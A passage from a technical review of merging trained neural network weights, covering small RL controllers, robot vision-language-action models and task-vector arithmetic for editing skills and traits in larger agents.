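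The small and large policies had average scores of 101.9 and 101.4 before the merge, so better starting policies do not explain the jump. After merging, the small policies kept 68% of their starting score and the large ones 91%. These starting scores are fairer baselines than the 99.7 given for separate policies, which Lawson and Qureshi took from the original Decision Transformer paper.

Two-thirds of GPT-2's advantage came from one robot, HalfCheetah, which scored 84.0 after the GPT-2 merge but 39.3 after the small one. The lower score is about what it gets when trained on medium recordings alone. Removing attention from the unmerged policy lowered its score to a similar level, 41.5. The small merged policy may have lost its ability to pick out the expert behaviour in mixed recordings. If so, much of the measured difference reflects a problem that a controller trained by live RL doesn't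 have.

Fisher weighting improved the merge at both sizes, from 69.8 to 74.4 and from 92.4 to 95.0. It gives each policy more influence over the weights to which its outputs are sensitive. For weight $j$, the merged value is

$$\theta_M^j=\frac{\sum_i F_i^j\,\theta_i^j}{\sum_i F_i^j},$$

where $F_i^j$ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of policy $i$'s output with respect to that weight. If a weight is 0.8 in a policy with a Fisher value of 9 and −0.4 in a policy with a value of 1, the result is 0.68. Plain averaging would give 0.2. Lawson and Qureshi first divided each policy's values by their total, because the size of the gradients varied between robots.

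### A shared base trained on control

One of Lawson and Qureshi's experiments follows the language-model recipe much more closely. They trained a single policy on medium recordings from all three robots, fine-tuned a copy for each robot on expert recordings, and merged the copies' transformers without retraining afterwards. This network was wider than their small one and larger than most small controllers, with about 9.5 million transformer weights, calculated from its dimensions.

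| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 72.0 | 39.9 | 74.9 |
| Separate experts | 108.3 | 70.5 | 108.8 |
| Plain average | 60.2 | 43.7 | 70.4 |
| Fisher-weighted average | 84.3 | 45.5 | 99.0 |

Plain averaging performed worse than the base on Hopper and Walker, although the Walker difference is within the variation between runs. Fisher weighting beat the base on every robot and kept 34% of the fine-tuning gain for Hopper, 18% for HalfCheetah and 71% for Walker. So merging without retraining can work for control policies that share a base trained on control, but these merges kept only part of what the experts had learned.

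The merged policies also remained usable. Averaging the randomly initialized transformers had reduced the reward to nearly zero, whereas the worst merged policy here still scored 43.7. The two experiments differ in network size and in the number of robots and recordings, as well as in starting point, so comparing them doesn't precisely measure the effect of the shared base. Their results are still consistent with the tests on image models.

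### Aligning policies that learned separately

Wang and colleagues wanted a fleet of robots to share skills without sending their recordings to a central computer. Each robot learns by imitation from its own data and uploads only its weights. Many of the policies are recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next. A recurrent layer sends its output back to itself, so any reordering of its units must apply to both sides of the matrix that does this:

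$$W_{\text{rec}}'=P\,W_{\text{rec}}\,P^\top .$$

Their method, FLEET-MERGE, works roughly as follows:

1. Average all the policies, using the current order of each one's units, to get a reference network.
2. Choose some of the policies and let the matrix that reorders each one's units take fractional values. Adjust it by gradient descent so that networks between that policy and the reference imitate the robot's own recordings well.
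3. Round the matrix to a true reordering, which assigns each unit to exactly one position.
4. Average the reordered policies to get a new reference, and repeat.

With a common reference, the order in which policies are merged doesn't affect the result. Each robot's data affects only its own reordering, so nobody has to pool the recordings.

In tests on robot arms, alignment lowered the performance barrier and, for some tasks, almost eliminated it. Wang and colleagues report that their method outperformed the alternatives by more than 50%. But the barrier tests used pairs of policies trained on the same recordings, so alignment only had to preserve one skill. The policies that used camera images also shared a frozen, pretrained vision network, and only the layers after it were trained separately.

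A harder test used five policies trained on different mixtures of tasks. FLEET-MERGE did better than plain averaging and *Git Re-Basin* at every level of difference between the mixtures. The robot-arm policies had four layers of 512 units each, or roughly half a million to a million weights in an ordinary network. This is good evidence that aligning hidden units helps in small controllers, at least those trained by imitation.

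The most impressive result, a single policy for 50 robot-arm tasks that performed about as well as joint training, needed repeated merging. The robots trained their networks for a while, merged them, and resumed training from the merged weights. After the first round, the networks all started from the same weights and had limited time to diverge before the next merge. This repeated averaging is closer to training one network across several robots than to merging finished policies.

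Tan and colleagues tested alignment on policies trained by live RL. Their networks, which have two hidden layers of 64 units and about 4,900 to 6,300 weights, are the best match for the Crazyflie controller. For each task, they trained two "parent" policies separately on slightly different versions. For example, one parent might learn to reach targets in the left half of the workspace and the other in the right half, or the two might control walkers that differ in which leg is strong.

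To match the units, they used optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Here the distance between two units is the distance between their incoming weights, so, like the weight matching in *Git Re-Basin*, the method needs no recorded activations. It makes a single pass from the first hidden layer to the output, then averages the matched weights.

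Tan and colleagues trained the fused policy further with RL on a third version of the task, such as reaching targets in both halves. They compared it with the plain average, the two parents and a policy trained from scratch, all after the same amount of training on the new version.

| Task | Fused policy | Plain average | Trained from scratch | Better parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 17.05 | 15.09 | 16.64 | 16.59 |
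| Walker | 1,521 | 580 | 972 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,810 | 1,853 | 2,244 | 2,751 |
| Seven-joint arm | −5.05 | −8.03 | −5.38 | −5.95 |

Plain averaging was a worse starting point than random weights in all four tasks. The fused policy was the best in every task, but each figure averages only ten test episodes. For the two arms, rewards varied far more between episodes than between methods. Only the Walker result is a large improvement over every alternative. The fused policy also benefited from the million training steps already used to train its parents.

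The results on the control tasks omit the fused policy's reward before any further training, which is the measurement that matters most for merging. The only indication of how well fusion works without retraining comes from a preliminary test on handwritten digits. Fusing a network that recognized zeros with one that recognized ones produced a network that identified some of each digit but missed others.

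### Linear policies have different symmetries

Wang and colleagues also merged linear policies that imitated optimal controllers for ten versions of a control problem, each with a different balance between accuracy and effort. If the policy sees the whole state of the system, it needs only a single matrix, so there are no hidden units to align. In this case, plain averaging sometimes did as well as training on all the data.

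If the policy sees only noisy measurements, it needs a memory. A linear policy with a memory $\hat x_t$ has the form

$$\hat x_t=A\hat x_{t-1}+By_t,\qquad u_t=C\hat x_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the measurement and $u_t$ the command. The coordinates of the memory are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $T$, the weights

$$(TAT^{-1},\;TB,\;CT^{-1})$$

give exactly the same commands as $(A,B,C)$. Reordering the memory is just one of these changes.

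For example, flipping the sign of the memory turns $(A,B,C)$ into $(A,-B,-C)$. The two policies behave identically, but their average is $(A,0,0)$, which always outputs a zero command. This average is the bottom row of the table for the example with the growing position error. If the memory is a single number, it has only one possible order, so reordering can't prevent this failure.

Wang and colleagues therefore searched over all invertible matrices for linear policies with a memory, which worked better than searching only over reorderings. For ordinary nonlinear networks, merges were worse when they didn't round the fractional matrices to true reorderings. A function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, so mixing units changes what the network computes. An alignment method that works for linear policies can therefore damage nonlinear ones.

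### Training policies to be averaged

Gaya and colleagues avoided the alignment problem by making averaging part of the training. They kept two sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and repeatedly drew random numbers $z$ between 0 and 1. For each one they ran the policy

$$\theta_z=z\theta_1+(1-z)\theta_2$$

and used its experience to improve both ends by live RL. Since any point on the line could be the next to act, training rewarded the whole line.

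The training loss included a penalty on the squared cosine between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to stop the two ends from becoming identical. By the end of training the cosine was zero. The policies still performed well on the training task, and the strength of the penalty made almost no difference. Separately trained policies would probably also have nearly perpendicular weights and yet average badly, so the cosine between two policies' weights doesn't determine whether they average well.

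The policies along the line also behaved differently. Given a recording from one of five policies, a classifier could identify the policy 82% of the time. Gaya and colleagues used this variety to cope with changes such as weaker gravity or smaller feet, trying several policies from the line in the changed environment and keeping the best. Across 16 variations of HalfCheetah, the chosen policies averaged 10,589, compared with 7,697 for a single policy trained in the usual way. Part of that gain comes from choosing among ten candidates. The best policies were rarely at the ends of the line, so most of them came from combining weights.

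These results show that averaging can work for ordinary control networks in live RL without pretraining. But the networks at both ends of the line learned the same task and influenced each other from the start. A drone developer could similarly train an acrobatic end and an inspection end together, changing the reward gradually along the line between them. Gaya and colleagues used a single reward, so their experiment doesn't show whether that would work.

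In their only live RL experiment, Wang and colleagues also averaged weights during training. They trained five policies, each with a different random seed, to balance a pole on a cart, and averaged the policies' weights every 10 to 1,000 attempts. Simple averaging worked across that range, and the merged policy did better than the individual policies did on average. Restarting from the same weights after every merge probably kept the policies compatible, and balancing a pole is one of the easiest standard control tasks.

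### Experiments that are still missing

None of these studies varies the width of policies trained from scratch while keeping the tasks and training method the same. Lawson and Qureshi come closest with GPT-2, but they also changed the pretraining. None of the studies reports the reward that two policies, trained separately with live RL on different tasks, obtain on those tasks immediately after a one-off merge. Tan and colleagues had suitable policies and could have measured this by running the merged policies before retraining.

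A recent review, *Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Patil and Ghofrani, 2026), suggests that such work is rare. It searched two engineering databases for studies that reuse trained RL models, with "model merging" and "weight averaging" among the search terms, and kept 15 studies from 570 records. Twelve transferred knowledge from one policy to another or trained one network to imitate another, one used an ensemble, and two combined updates from several agents during training. None tested a single merge of policies after training. The review isn't exhaustive, since one person screened the records and it omits both the Decision Transformer and the optimal-transport experiments.

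The merges from 2025 and 2026 found in a brief search all started from pretrained models. They include McClendon's language agents and the robot models in *Train Together or Merge Later?* (2026). The search found no recent merge of RL policies trained from scratch and no experiment on their width, but it was too limited to rule them out.

Policies suitable for a merging test with a shared base already exist. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyngset, Raanaas et al., 2026) trained a robot-arm policy with online RL to pick up and place an object, then fine-tuned copies for six other tasks, such as opening a drawer and using a hammer. The full network has 675,609 weights, about half in the policy and the rest in the critic. In four of these six tasks, fine-tuning succeeded consistently even with the smallest version of LoRA, which trains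 only 4,082 weights.

A small controller can therefore learn some new skills through a very restricted change to a shared base. Lyngset and colleagues designed their specialists for a library from which a supervisor picks one policy at a time, so they had no need to merge them. The specialists all use the same 39 observations and the same robot arm, so even their input and output layers could be merged. Adding two of their task vectors to the base policy and running the result on both tasks would measure interference in a small controller without any retraining to obscure it.

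## Merging robot policies built on pretrained models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) control robots but start from a pretrained network, so merging them helps separate the effect of control from the effect of lacking a pretrained base. Developers make a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text, and fine-tuning it on recordings of people operating robots. The resulting policy receives camera images and an instruction, such as "open the drawer", and outputs movements.

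Some VLAs output each movement as a series of tokens, as the original model outputs words. Others pass signals from the pretrained network, the backbone, to an extra network that produces motor commands. Papers often call this network an "action expert", but "action module" avoids confusion with the experts in a merge. Developers train some action modules from random weights and pretrain others on robot recordings.

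Ordinary merging often leaves a VLA unable to complete any task, even though VLAs, like language models, are built on a pretrained base. The lack of such a base is therefore a less obvious explanation when small controllers fail to merge.

### Merging experts for different skills

*MergeVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. It fine-tunes one expert for each group and merges the four experts. The table shows average success rates.

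| Model | Action module | Merging rule | Separate experts | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 7 billion weights | None | Task arithmetic | 76.5% | 0% |
| OpenVLA | None | Task arithmetic with task masks | 76.5% | 62.4% |
| VLA-Adapter, 0.68 billion weights | From random weights | Task arithmetic, with or without masks | 98.5% | 0% |
| VLA-Adapter | From random weights | Masks, final action block kept separate | 98.5% | 23.1% |
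| MergeVLA, 0.68 billion weights | Redesigned, from random weights | Masks, final action block kept separate | 96.7% | 89.7% |

OpenVLA outputs actions as tokens, so newly initialized weights in an action module can't explain its failure. It also has more than a million times as many weights as the Crazyflie controller. Size and a shared pretrained base were therefore not enough to make task arithmetic work. The scaling factor $\lambda$ may have been part of the problem. Fu and colleagues add task vectors at full strength by default, and if they did so for OpenVLA, a smaller $\lambda$ might have preserved some performance.

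They blame the backbone's failure on conflict between the experts' LoRA updates, and use task masks to reduce it. For each task $m$, the mask keeps an entry of the merged task vector only if

$$|\tau_m|>c\,|\tau_{\text{merge}}-\tau_m|,$$

where $c$ is 0.6 by default. Elsewhere the weight returns to its base value. Suppose an expert raised a weight by 0.3. If the merged change is +0.5, the mask keeps it, because 0.3 is larger than 0.6 × 0.2. If the merged change is −0.4, the mask removes it, because 0.3 is smaller than 0.6 × 0.7.

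With four tasks, more than 75% of the weights were in exactly one task's mask. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign of severe conflict, but some of it would happen by chance. For two unrelated Gaussian task vectors of equal length, added at full strength, about 69% of the weights would be in exactly one mask. The chance figure for four vectors is lower, so the experts' large changes probably do fall on different weights to some extent. That needn't make merging harder, since changes unique to one agent did almost no harm to other tasks in the RL language agents that Yuan, Shi and colleagues merged. Removing the other experts' changes raised OpenVLA's success from 0% to 62.4%, which is better evidence of interference.

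### Redesigning the action module

Masks alone did not help VLA-Adapter, whose action module starts from random weights. The distance between experts' action modules was moderate in the early blocks and rose sharply in the last ones. Fu and colleagues attribute this to self-attention, which lets each block build on task-specific signals from earlier blocks.

The redesigned module drops self-attention and uses only cross-attention, which draws information from the backbone. Its new gate always keeps the sign of the backbone's signals, whereas the original gate could reverse it. With task arithmetic as the merging rule, these two changes raised success from 23.1% to 89.7%. With TIES instead, success reached 90.2%.

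This is strong evidence that architecture affects merging, but the two changes were made together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The merged policy also keeps a separate mask and final action block for each task, so it isn't a single set of weights in the usual sense. A routing step uses the first camera image to choose which mask and block to use, and a bad choice can make a good merge fail. One version had 0% success on one of the four groups because the router picked the wrong task.

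Plain averaging worked for the early blocks of the redesigned module, which is surprising if each expert's module started from different random weights. Fu and colleagues describe identical initialization in their introduction, but their method section says the modules share no initialization. If the modules did start from different weights, nothing had put their units in a common order. The early blocks might then average well because the policy depends little on them and mostly on the backbone.

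More of the module had to stay separate when the robots differed. The researchers merged policies for three two-armed robots, each doing a different task. When they kept the module's last two blocks separate, success at the task of handing over a physical block fell from 46% to 0%. Keeping the last three separate raised it to 38%. On three cube-moving tasks with a real arm, the TIES version matched the separate experts at 90%, while task arithmetic reached 67%.

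### A shared action interface

*Train Together or Merge Later?*, from the same laboratory, attributes part of the failure to the VLA's action interface, which translates between physical actions and internal signals. The interface consists of an encoder for actions, a decoder that turns signals back into actions, and normalization, which rescales movements to a standard range. If one expert's recordings contain movements of up to 10 cm and another's up to 50 cm, an internal value of 0.5 can represent 5 cm in the first expert and 25 cm in the second. Averaging the experts' other weights then combines networks that use incompatible scales.

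The encoder and the layers after it can also compensate for each other. Suppose one expert multiplies a signal by 2 in the encoder and by 0.5 in the next layer, while another multiplies it by 0.5 and then by 2. Both leave the signal unchanged, but averaging their weights gives a policy that multiplies it by 1.25 twice, which makes it 56% too large. The linear policies with a memory had a similar problem, because different weights could produce the same commands.

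The researchers' solution is to freeze the base model's interface and fine-tune only the hidden layers of the action module. They tested it on GR00T N1.5, a pretrained VLA from Nvidia, with a separate expert for each of 18 simulated kitchen tasks. Experts trained this way performed about as well as ordinary ones (65.6% compared with 64.1%), but the merged policies' average success across four standard merging methods rose from 17.0% to 52.8%. In one kitchen scene, the average of the ordinary experts made the robot's base drift 54 cm when it should have stayed still. With the shared interface, the drift was at most 0.1 cm.

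To see which part of the interface mattered most, the researchers changed one part of each ordinary expert and left the rest alone.

| Change to the expert | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 64.1% |
| Replace its encoder with the experts' average | 17.1% |
| Replace its decoder with the experts' average | 60.4% |
| Replace its normalization with the base model's | 12.3% |

The decoder, the part closest to the motors, tolerated averaging well. So the layers nearest the output aren't always the hardest to merge, although the results with MergeVLA's final block might suggest they are. Normalization is especially easy to get wrong, but developers of small controllers can avoid this failure by using the same scaling for every policy they intend to merge.

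A shared interface didn't remove the interference. With it, ordinary merges rose from 0% success to between 14% and 28% on ten longer LIBERO tasks, while the separate experts reached 80.8%. The merged policies met 54% to 61% of the goal conditions on average, so they often completed only part of a task.

The paper's own method, PolicyWeave, avoids most of this interference by rarely merging experts. At the start of each attempt, it measures how strongly each expert's weight changes respond to the image and instruction, then chooses the best match. It merges several experts only when the ranking is unstable. On the longer LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 75.4% of the time and used 1.08 experts on average. Always merging the top two experts gave 66.2%, compared with 73.2% for using the top one alone.

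Merging helped in the uncertain cases, where PolicyWeave succeeded 63.6% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the top expert alone. The percentages imply that there were only 33 such attempts, so PolicyWeave's high scores are mainly evidence that it can identify the right expert.

### Robot experts trained further by RL

*Train Together or Merge Later?* also includes a rare test of merging robot policies trained by live RL. The researchers trained each kitchen expert further by RL and repeated the merges. The "kept" columns show the merged score divided by the separate experts' score at the same stage.

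| Policy | Before RL | Kept | After RL | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experts | 65.6% | | 76.2% | |
| Plain average | 49.6% | 76% | 52.3% | 69% |
| TIES | 52.9% | 81% | 54.2% | 71% |
| SSR-Merge, designed for LoRA | 58.9% | 90% | 62.8% | 82% |
| PolicyWeave | 64.7% | 99% | 74.1% | 97% |
| One policy trained on all tasks | 58.1% | | 60.7% | |

RL improved every merge, but ordinary merging kept a smaller share of the experts' performance after RL than before it. *Enough is as good as a feast* found that RL language-model experts lost less performance when merged than SFT experts did. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the kitchen experts learned from demonstrations first and then from reward, so their task vectors contain both sets of changes. The kitchen comparison shows that adding RL doesn't make an existing SFT expert easier to merge, but it doesn't test how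 experts trained only by RL would merge.

SSR-Merge also scored slightly higher than joint training before and after RL. Joint training is a weaker standard here than in most of the language-model studies, because a single policy did not learn all 18 tasks well.

### When a merged humanoid starts walking

A pretrained action module doesn't guarantee a good merge either. *GeoMerge-OPD* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned experts from one pretrained VLA for a simulated humanoid robot on three tasks: closing a door, opening an oven and bending down to pick something up. It then merged both the backbone and the action module. With the merged policy, the robot kept trying to walk when it should have bent down on the spot.

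To find out why, Yang and colleagues measured how each expert's weight changes alter a layer's output on real inputs from a task. For a change $\Delta W_t$ and inputs $x$ from task $t$, the size of this response is

$$\mathbb E_t\|\Delta W_t\,x\|^2 .$$

This is a better guide to likely interference than a count of signs, because it ignores changes that the task's inputs never activate. The top five directions accounted for 93% of the door expert's response and 78% of the bending expert's. Along the bending expert's main directions, the two experts' responses had a median cosine of −0.73, so they largely opposed each other. That fits the behaviour, since closing the door requires walking and bending down requires standing still.

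Yang and colleagues then added a penalty during fine-tuning that spreads each expert's response over more directions. The cosine rose to −0.31, and the merged policy bent down successfully in three of ten attempts, up from none. The separate experts trained with this penalty succeeded in all 30 attempts across the three tasks, but the policy merged with the best of three methods succeeded in only 12. On LIBERO, with a different pretrained VLA, the separate experts averaged 99.3% success and the merged policies averaged between 58.8% and 73.2%.

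Further training raised the merged policy's success to 26 of 30 on the humanoid and 97.1% on LIBERO. In this training, the merged policy acts in the simulator and learns to match the relevant expert's actions in the situations it reaches. The same training produced only 23% success on the humanoid when it began from a merge of experts trained without the penalty.

Joint training failed in a similar way. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on all three humanoid tasks together produced a policy that succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts and never managed to bend down and pick up the object. Combining weights after training therefore can't explain all the poor merges, because these tasks were hard to fit into one policy even with all the recordings available.

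### Specialists that answer in text

Merging works much better for models that reason about the physical world but have no action module. In *UNITE*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four specialists from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B for locating objects, spatial reasoning, navigation and driving questions. The strongest ordinary merges kept an average of about 99% of the best specialist's score over 22 tests of understanding. Some losses on individual tests were large. On one set of driving questions, the specialist scored 58.8 and the model merged by plain averaging scored 40.1.

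They also tested the models on navigation, where the model must follow directions through a building and each move changes what it sees next. The navigation specialist reached its destination 57.5% of the time.

| Merging method | Navigation success |
|---|---|
| Fisher weighting | 55.2% |
| Plain average | 54.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 48.7% |
| TIES | 30.9% |

Acting in a loop therefore doesn't by itself make averaging fail. But the test is easier than it looks, because two of the four averaged networks could already navigate. The spatial-reasoning specialist succeeded 56.8% of the time, almost as often as the navigation specialist. Navigation may also tolerate small errors better than grasping does.

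The UNITE design keeps more of each specialist. It averages the attention layers and other shared parts, but stores every specialist's feed-forward layers separately, and a small router sends each token to one of them. To save space, it represents specialist $e$'s weight matrix as

$$\widehat W_e=C+\operatorname{diag}(a_e)\,S_e,$$

where $C$ is a matrix common to all specialists, $S_e$ contains only +1s and −1s, and $a_e$ sets their size in each row. The whole model takes 20.3 GB, compared with 17.5 GB for one specialist and 70.1 GB for four.

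With a trained router, the merged model completed 59.6% of the navigation tasks, slightly more than the specialist. Before the router was trained, it completed 57.0%. The training data included navigation examples, so the gain over the specialist didn't come from merging alone. On average over the 22 tests, the merged model was no better than the strongest ordinary merges, and it did much worse on a video test (46.7, compared with 63.6 for plain averaging). Tao and colleagues leave VLAs with action modules to future work.

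### Merging a policy with its own ancestor

Merging is also more successful when the two networks are a fine-tuned policy and the pretrained policy it came from. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, used the simplest possible rule:

$$\theta_m=(1-\lambda)\theta_0+\lambda\theta_1=\theta_0+\lambda\tau_1 .$$

Researchers fine-tuned a general robot policy on 50 to 100 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard or putting plates in a rack, then moved its weights part of the way back to their original values. This is task arithmetic with a single task vector. In scenes unlike the demonstrations, the merged policies succeeded more than 60% of the time on the plates and nearly 80% on the whiteboard, compared with 30% to 50% for other fine-tuning methods. They also performed about as well as the original policy on 44 other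 tasks.

The curvature estimate suggests why this is easier than merging two specialists. No second task vector moves the expert's weights in a new direction, so its loss rises only because merging undoes part of its fine-tuning. This rise is proportional to $(1-\lambda)^2$. At $\lambda=0.8$, it is 4% of the rise from undoing the fine-tuning completely, and at $\lambda=0.5$, it is 25%. Merging also reduces the estimated harm to the base model's older skills, which is proportional to $\lambda^2$.

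The ancestor needs to be capable, though. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues repeated the plates experiment with base policies pretrained on about 20,000 robot recordings, on 76,000, and on those 76,000 plus a larger private collection. More pretraining made merging more helpful in unfamiliar scenes but had little effect in familiar ones. This resembles the PaLM-2 result, in which a better base improved merging. They also added two skills in sequence, merging after each round of fine-tuning, and the final policy kept the first skill better than one trained without merging.

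In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) interpolated between a vision-language-action model (VLA), π0-FAST, and its ancestor, a vision-language model that can't control a robot at all. Fine-tuning had cost the VLA most of its ancestor's ability to describe pictures, and they were trying to restore it. π0-FAST averaged 80% success on three groups of LIBERO tasks. With the VLA's weight $\lambda$ at 0.9, success fell to about 12%, and at 0.7 or below it was zero.

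The curvature estimate fails badly here. It predicts that at $\lambda=0.9$ the loss rises by only 1% as much as it does when the task vector is removed completely. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues used a version of the same VLA in their real-robot tests, and interpolation worked well. The main difference is that their ancestor was already a robot policy, so the task vector contained only one new skill. In the experiment by Aissi and colleagues, the task vector contained everything the model had learned about moving a robot, as it would for a small controller trained from random weights.

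Aissi and colleagues did recover both abilities, but only with a much finer method. They split each layer's task vector into separate directions with singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple ones, and gave each direction its own scaling number:

$$\theta_m=\theta_0+\sum_k \lambda_k\,\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top .$$

They then trained these scaling numbers, about 380,000 in all, on both robot actions and picture descriptions. With another VLA, π0.5, the resulting model averaged 90% success and described pictures almost as well as the original model. When they trained only one scaling number per layer, success was about 4%.

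Keeping only the 16 largest directions in each layer was enough to restore the descriptions, but success at robot tasks was zero and exceeded 90% only with 1,024 directions. The kitchen experts in *Train Together or Merge Later?* learned their tasks with changes limited to eight directions per layer, because they started from a model that could already control a robot. The number of directions a skill requires therefore depends heavily on what the base model can already do.

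### Pretrained and new parts inside one model

Three of these studies treat the parts of a VLA separately, and together they give no simple ranking of which parts merge best. In MergeVLA, the pretrained backbone needed task masks, while most of the new action module could simply be averaged once it had been redesigned. In GR00T, the encoder was fragile but the decoder was not, although both came from a pretrained model. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues found in simulation that moving only the language backbone back towards its pretrained weights worked about as well as moving the whole model. Their best setting left the fine-tuned vision layers and action module unchanged.

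The LIBERO merges by Yang and colleagues give some evidence that pretraining the action module helps merging. They merged all parts of their experts without masks and still kept up to 73% success, while VLA-Adapter, which has a new action module, fell to zero. But the two models also differ in their backbones, merging methods and fine-tuning penalties. OpenVLA also fell to zero, even though it has no new module.

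Some of the failures may also come from overtraining. Longer training made image and language experts harder to merge. Yang and colleagues trained their experts for 15,000 to 30,000 steps, whereas the best merges of small image and language models used a few hundred. Steps in different models aren't equivalent, especially when LoRA limits the changes to the weights, and none of the studies that merged robot specialists reports how success after merging varies with training length.

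A cleaner test would train two sets of experts on the same tasks, starting from one pretrained VLA. One set would keep the pretrained action module. The other would replace it with a module of the same design, starting from the same random weights in every expert. Both sets would use the same action interface, and the comparison would be repeated at several training lengths. The difference between the two sets after merging would measure the effect of pretraining the action module.

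## What the evidence implies for controlling very large RL agents

Controlling an agent by weight arithmetic would mean changing its behaviour by editing its weights directly, without further training. A developer would take a trained agent with weights $\theta$ and compute

$$\theta_{\text{edit}}=\theta+\sum_i\alpha_i\tau_i,$$

where each $\tau_i$ is a task vector for one behaviour. A positive $\alpha_i$ adds the behaviour, a negative one removes it, and its size sets the strength. This demands more than a merge does. An average of two experts succeeds if both skills survive, whereas a removal has to eliminate one behaviour and leave all the others alone.

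### Removing a robot's skills by subtraction

Wang, Guo and colleagues (*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, 2026) tested task-vector subtraction on a robot policy of the MergeVLA design that could perform ten simulated tasks. They fine-tuned a separate expert for each task, subtracted one expert's task vector at a time from the ten-task policy, and ran each edited policy on all ten tasks.

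At full strength, subtraction removed five of the skills, cutting their success to 15% or less, while the other tasks kept an average of 57.8% of their original success. Subtraction failed to remove three skills, two of which showed no loss. In the other two cases, it removed the intended skill but ruined all the others. The researchers chose the best strength for each of the five removable skills, then tested the edited policies from new starting positions.

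| Skill removed | Strength | Success at that skill | Success kept on the other nine | Success at the worst of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 0 (opening a drawer) | 0.75 | 0% | 78% | 35% |
| Task 2 | 1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Task 3 | 1.0 | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Task 5 | 1.0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Task 6 | 1.25 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

All five skills stayed removed, but every edit badly damaged at least one other skill. The strength needed to remove a skill was also close to the strength that broke the policy. The drawer subtraction removed the drawer skill at both strength 0.75 and full strength, but average success on three other tasks fell from about 75% to 38% between the two. At strength 1.5, all ten tasks failed.

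Adding the drawer vector $\tau$ to the policy, which could already open drawers, cut success to 50%, and subtracting it cut success to zero. Near a minimum, the curvature estimate gives the same harm for $\tau$ and $-\tau$, so an edit of this length was evidently outside the range where the estimate works.

Removals didn't combine well either. Subtracting two task vectors at 0.71 of full strength left the remaining skills with 10% success, and subtracting three or more at still lower strengths left them with 0%.

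The removed drawer skill also came back quickly. After 250 steps of retraining, the edited policy opened the drawer in 17 of 20 attempts, while a policy that had never learned the task still failed every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that subtraction probably hid the skill without erasing it. An agent that continues to learn after the edit could therefore regain the skill. This policy learned by imitation, though, so the experiment doesn't show how easily subtraction would remove a skill learned by RL.

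### Adjusting traits in language models

Subtraction has worked better on the tone of text, as when Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a more careful way to isolate a trait. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to show the trait and another to show its opposite, then subtracts one task vector from the other:

$$(\theta_+-\theta_0)-(\theta_--\theta_0)=\theta_+-\theta_- .$$

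Changes common to both copies, such as learning the format of the training examples, cancel out, but random variation from the two training runs remains. Khan and colleagues found that such noise made up most of their specialists' vectors. Even so, the method changed traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and its effects often generalized further than those of activation steering, which alters a network's internal signals while it runs.

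Wang, Zhou and colleagues scale the difference between models trained on contrasting styles to set how strongly a text shows a style, in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) aims to build similar directions without fine-tuning, and requires that adding two of them produce both traits.

Small errors in style do little harm because a reply that is slightly too formal is still usable, whereas a robot that stops slightly short of a drawer handle fails to open the drawer. An RL agent that takes many steps, each depending on the last, is closer to the robot in this respect, even if all its actions are text.

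### What kind of agent developers build today

A very large RL agent could be a pretrained language model given a moderate amount of RL, a pretrained model given so much RL that its weights move far from those of the base model, or a network trained by RL from random weights.

Today's leading agents start from pretrained models. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe in which developers train several experts from one checkpoint, often by RL, and then transfer their skills to a single model. Its examples include DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how leading developers, including OpenAI, have shifted towards training pretrained models further with large amounts of RL.

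Figures for how much RL these models receive are harder to find. Digital Applied (2026), a secondary source, reports that the software company Cursor used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model, though post-training can include methods other than RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to smaller training runs and predicts that the best share of compute to use for RL rises with total compute.

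But compute is a poor measure of how far the weights move, because RL uses much of its compute to generate attempts. *Replay, Don't Resample* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one run combining RL with distillation, generation took 340 of the 350 seconds in an average training step. An agent can therefore receive an enormous amount of RL and still be close to its base model. None of these sources reports how far a leading agent's weights are from its base model, so we can't tell whether its RL counts as moderate or extreme for merging.

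### A pretrained model with moderate RL

The merging results apply most directly to very large RL agents. Yue and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight language model on examples of tool use, then trained three experts from it by RL. The experts learned to solve mathematics problems with a code tool, answer questions by searching, and query databases in SQL.

| Model | Mathematics | Search | SQL | Mean |
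|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.3 | 22.4 | 14.9 | 28.2 |
| Plain average | 56.6 | 29.4 | 52.5 | 46.1 |
| TIES merge | 60.0 | 42.6 | 67.7 | 56.8 |
| Separate experts | 65.2 | 43.0 | 69.6 | 59.3 |

TIES kept 92% of the experts' mean gain over the starting model, and plain averaging kept 58%. Averaging three experts shrinks each one's change to a third, which probably explains much of the difference.

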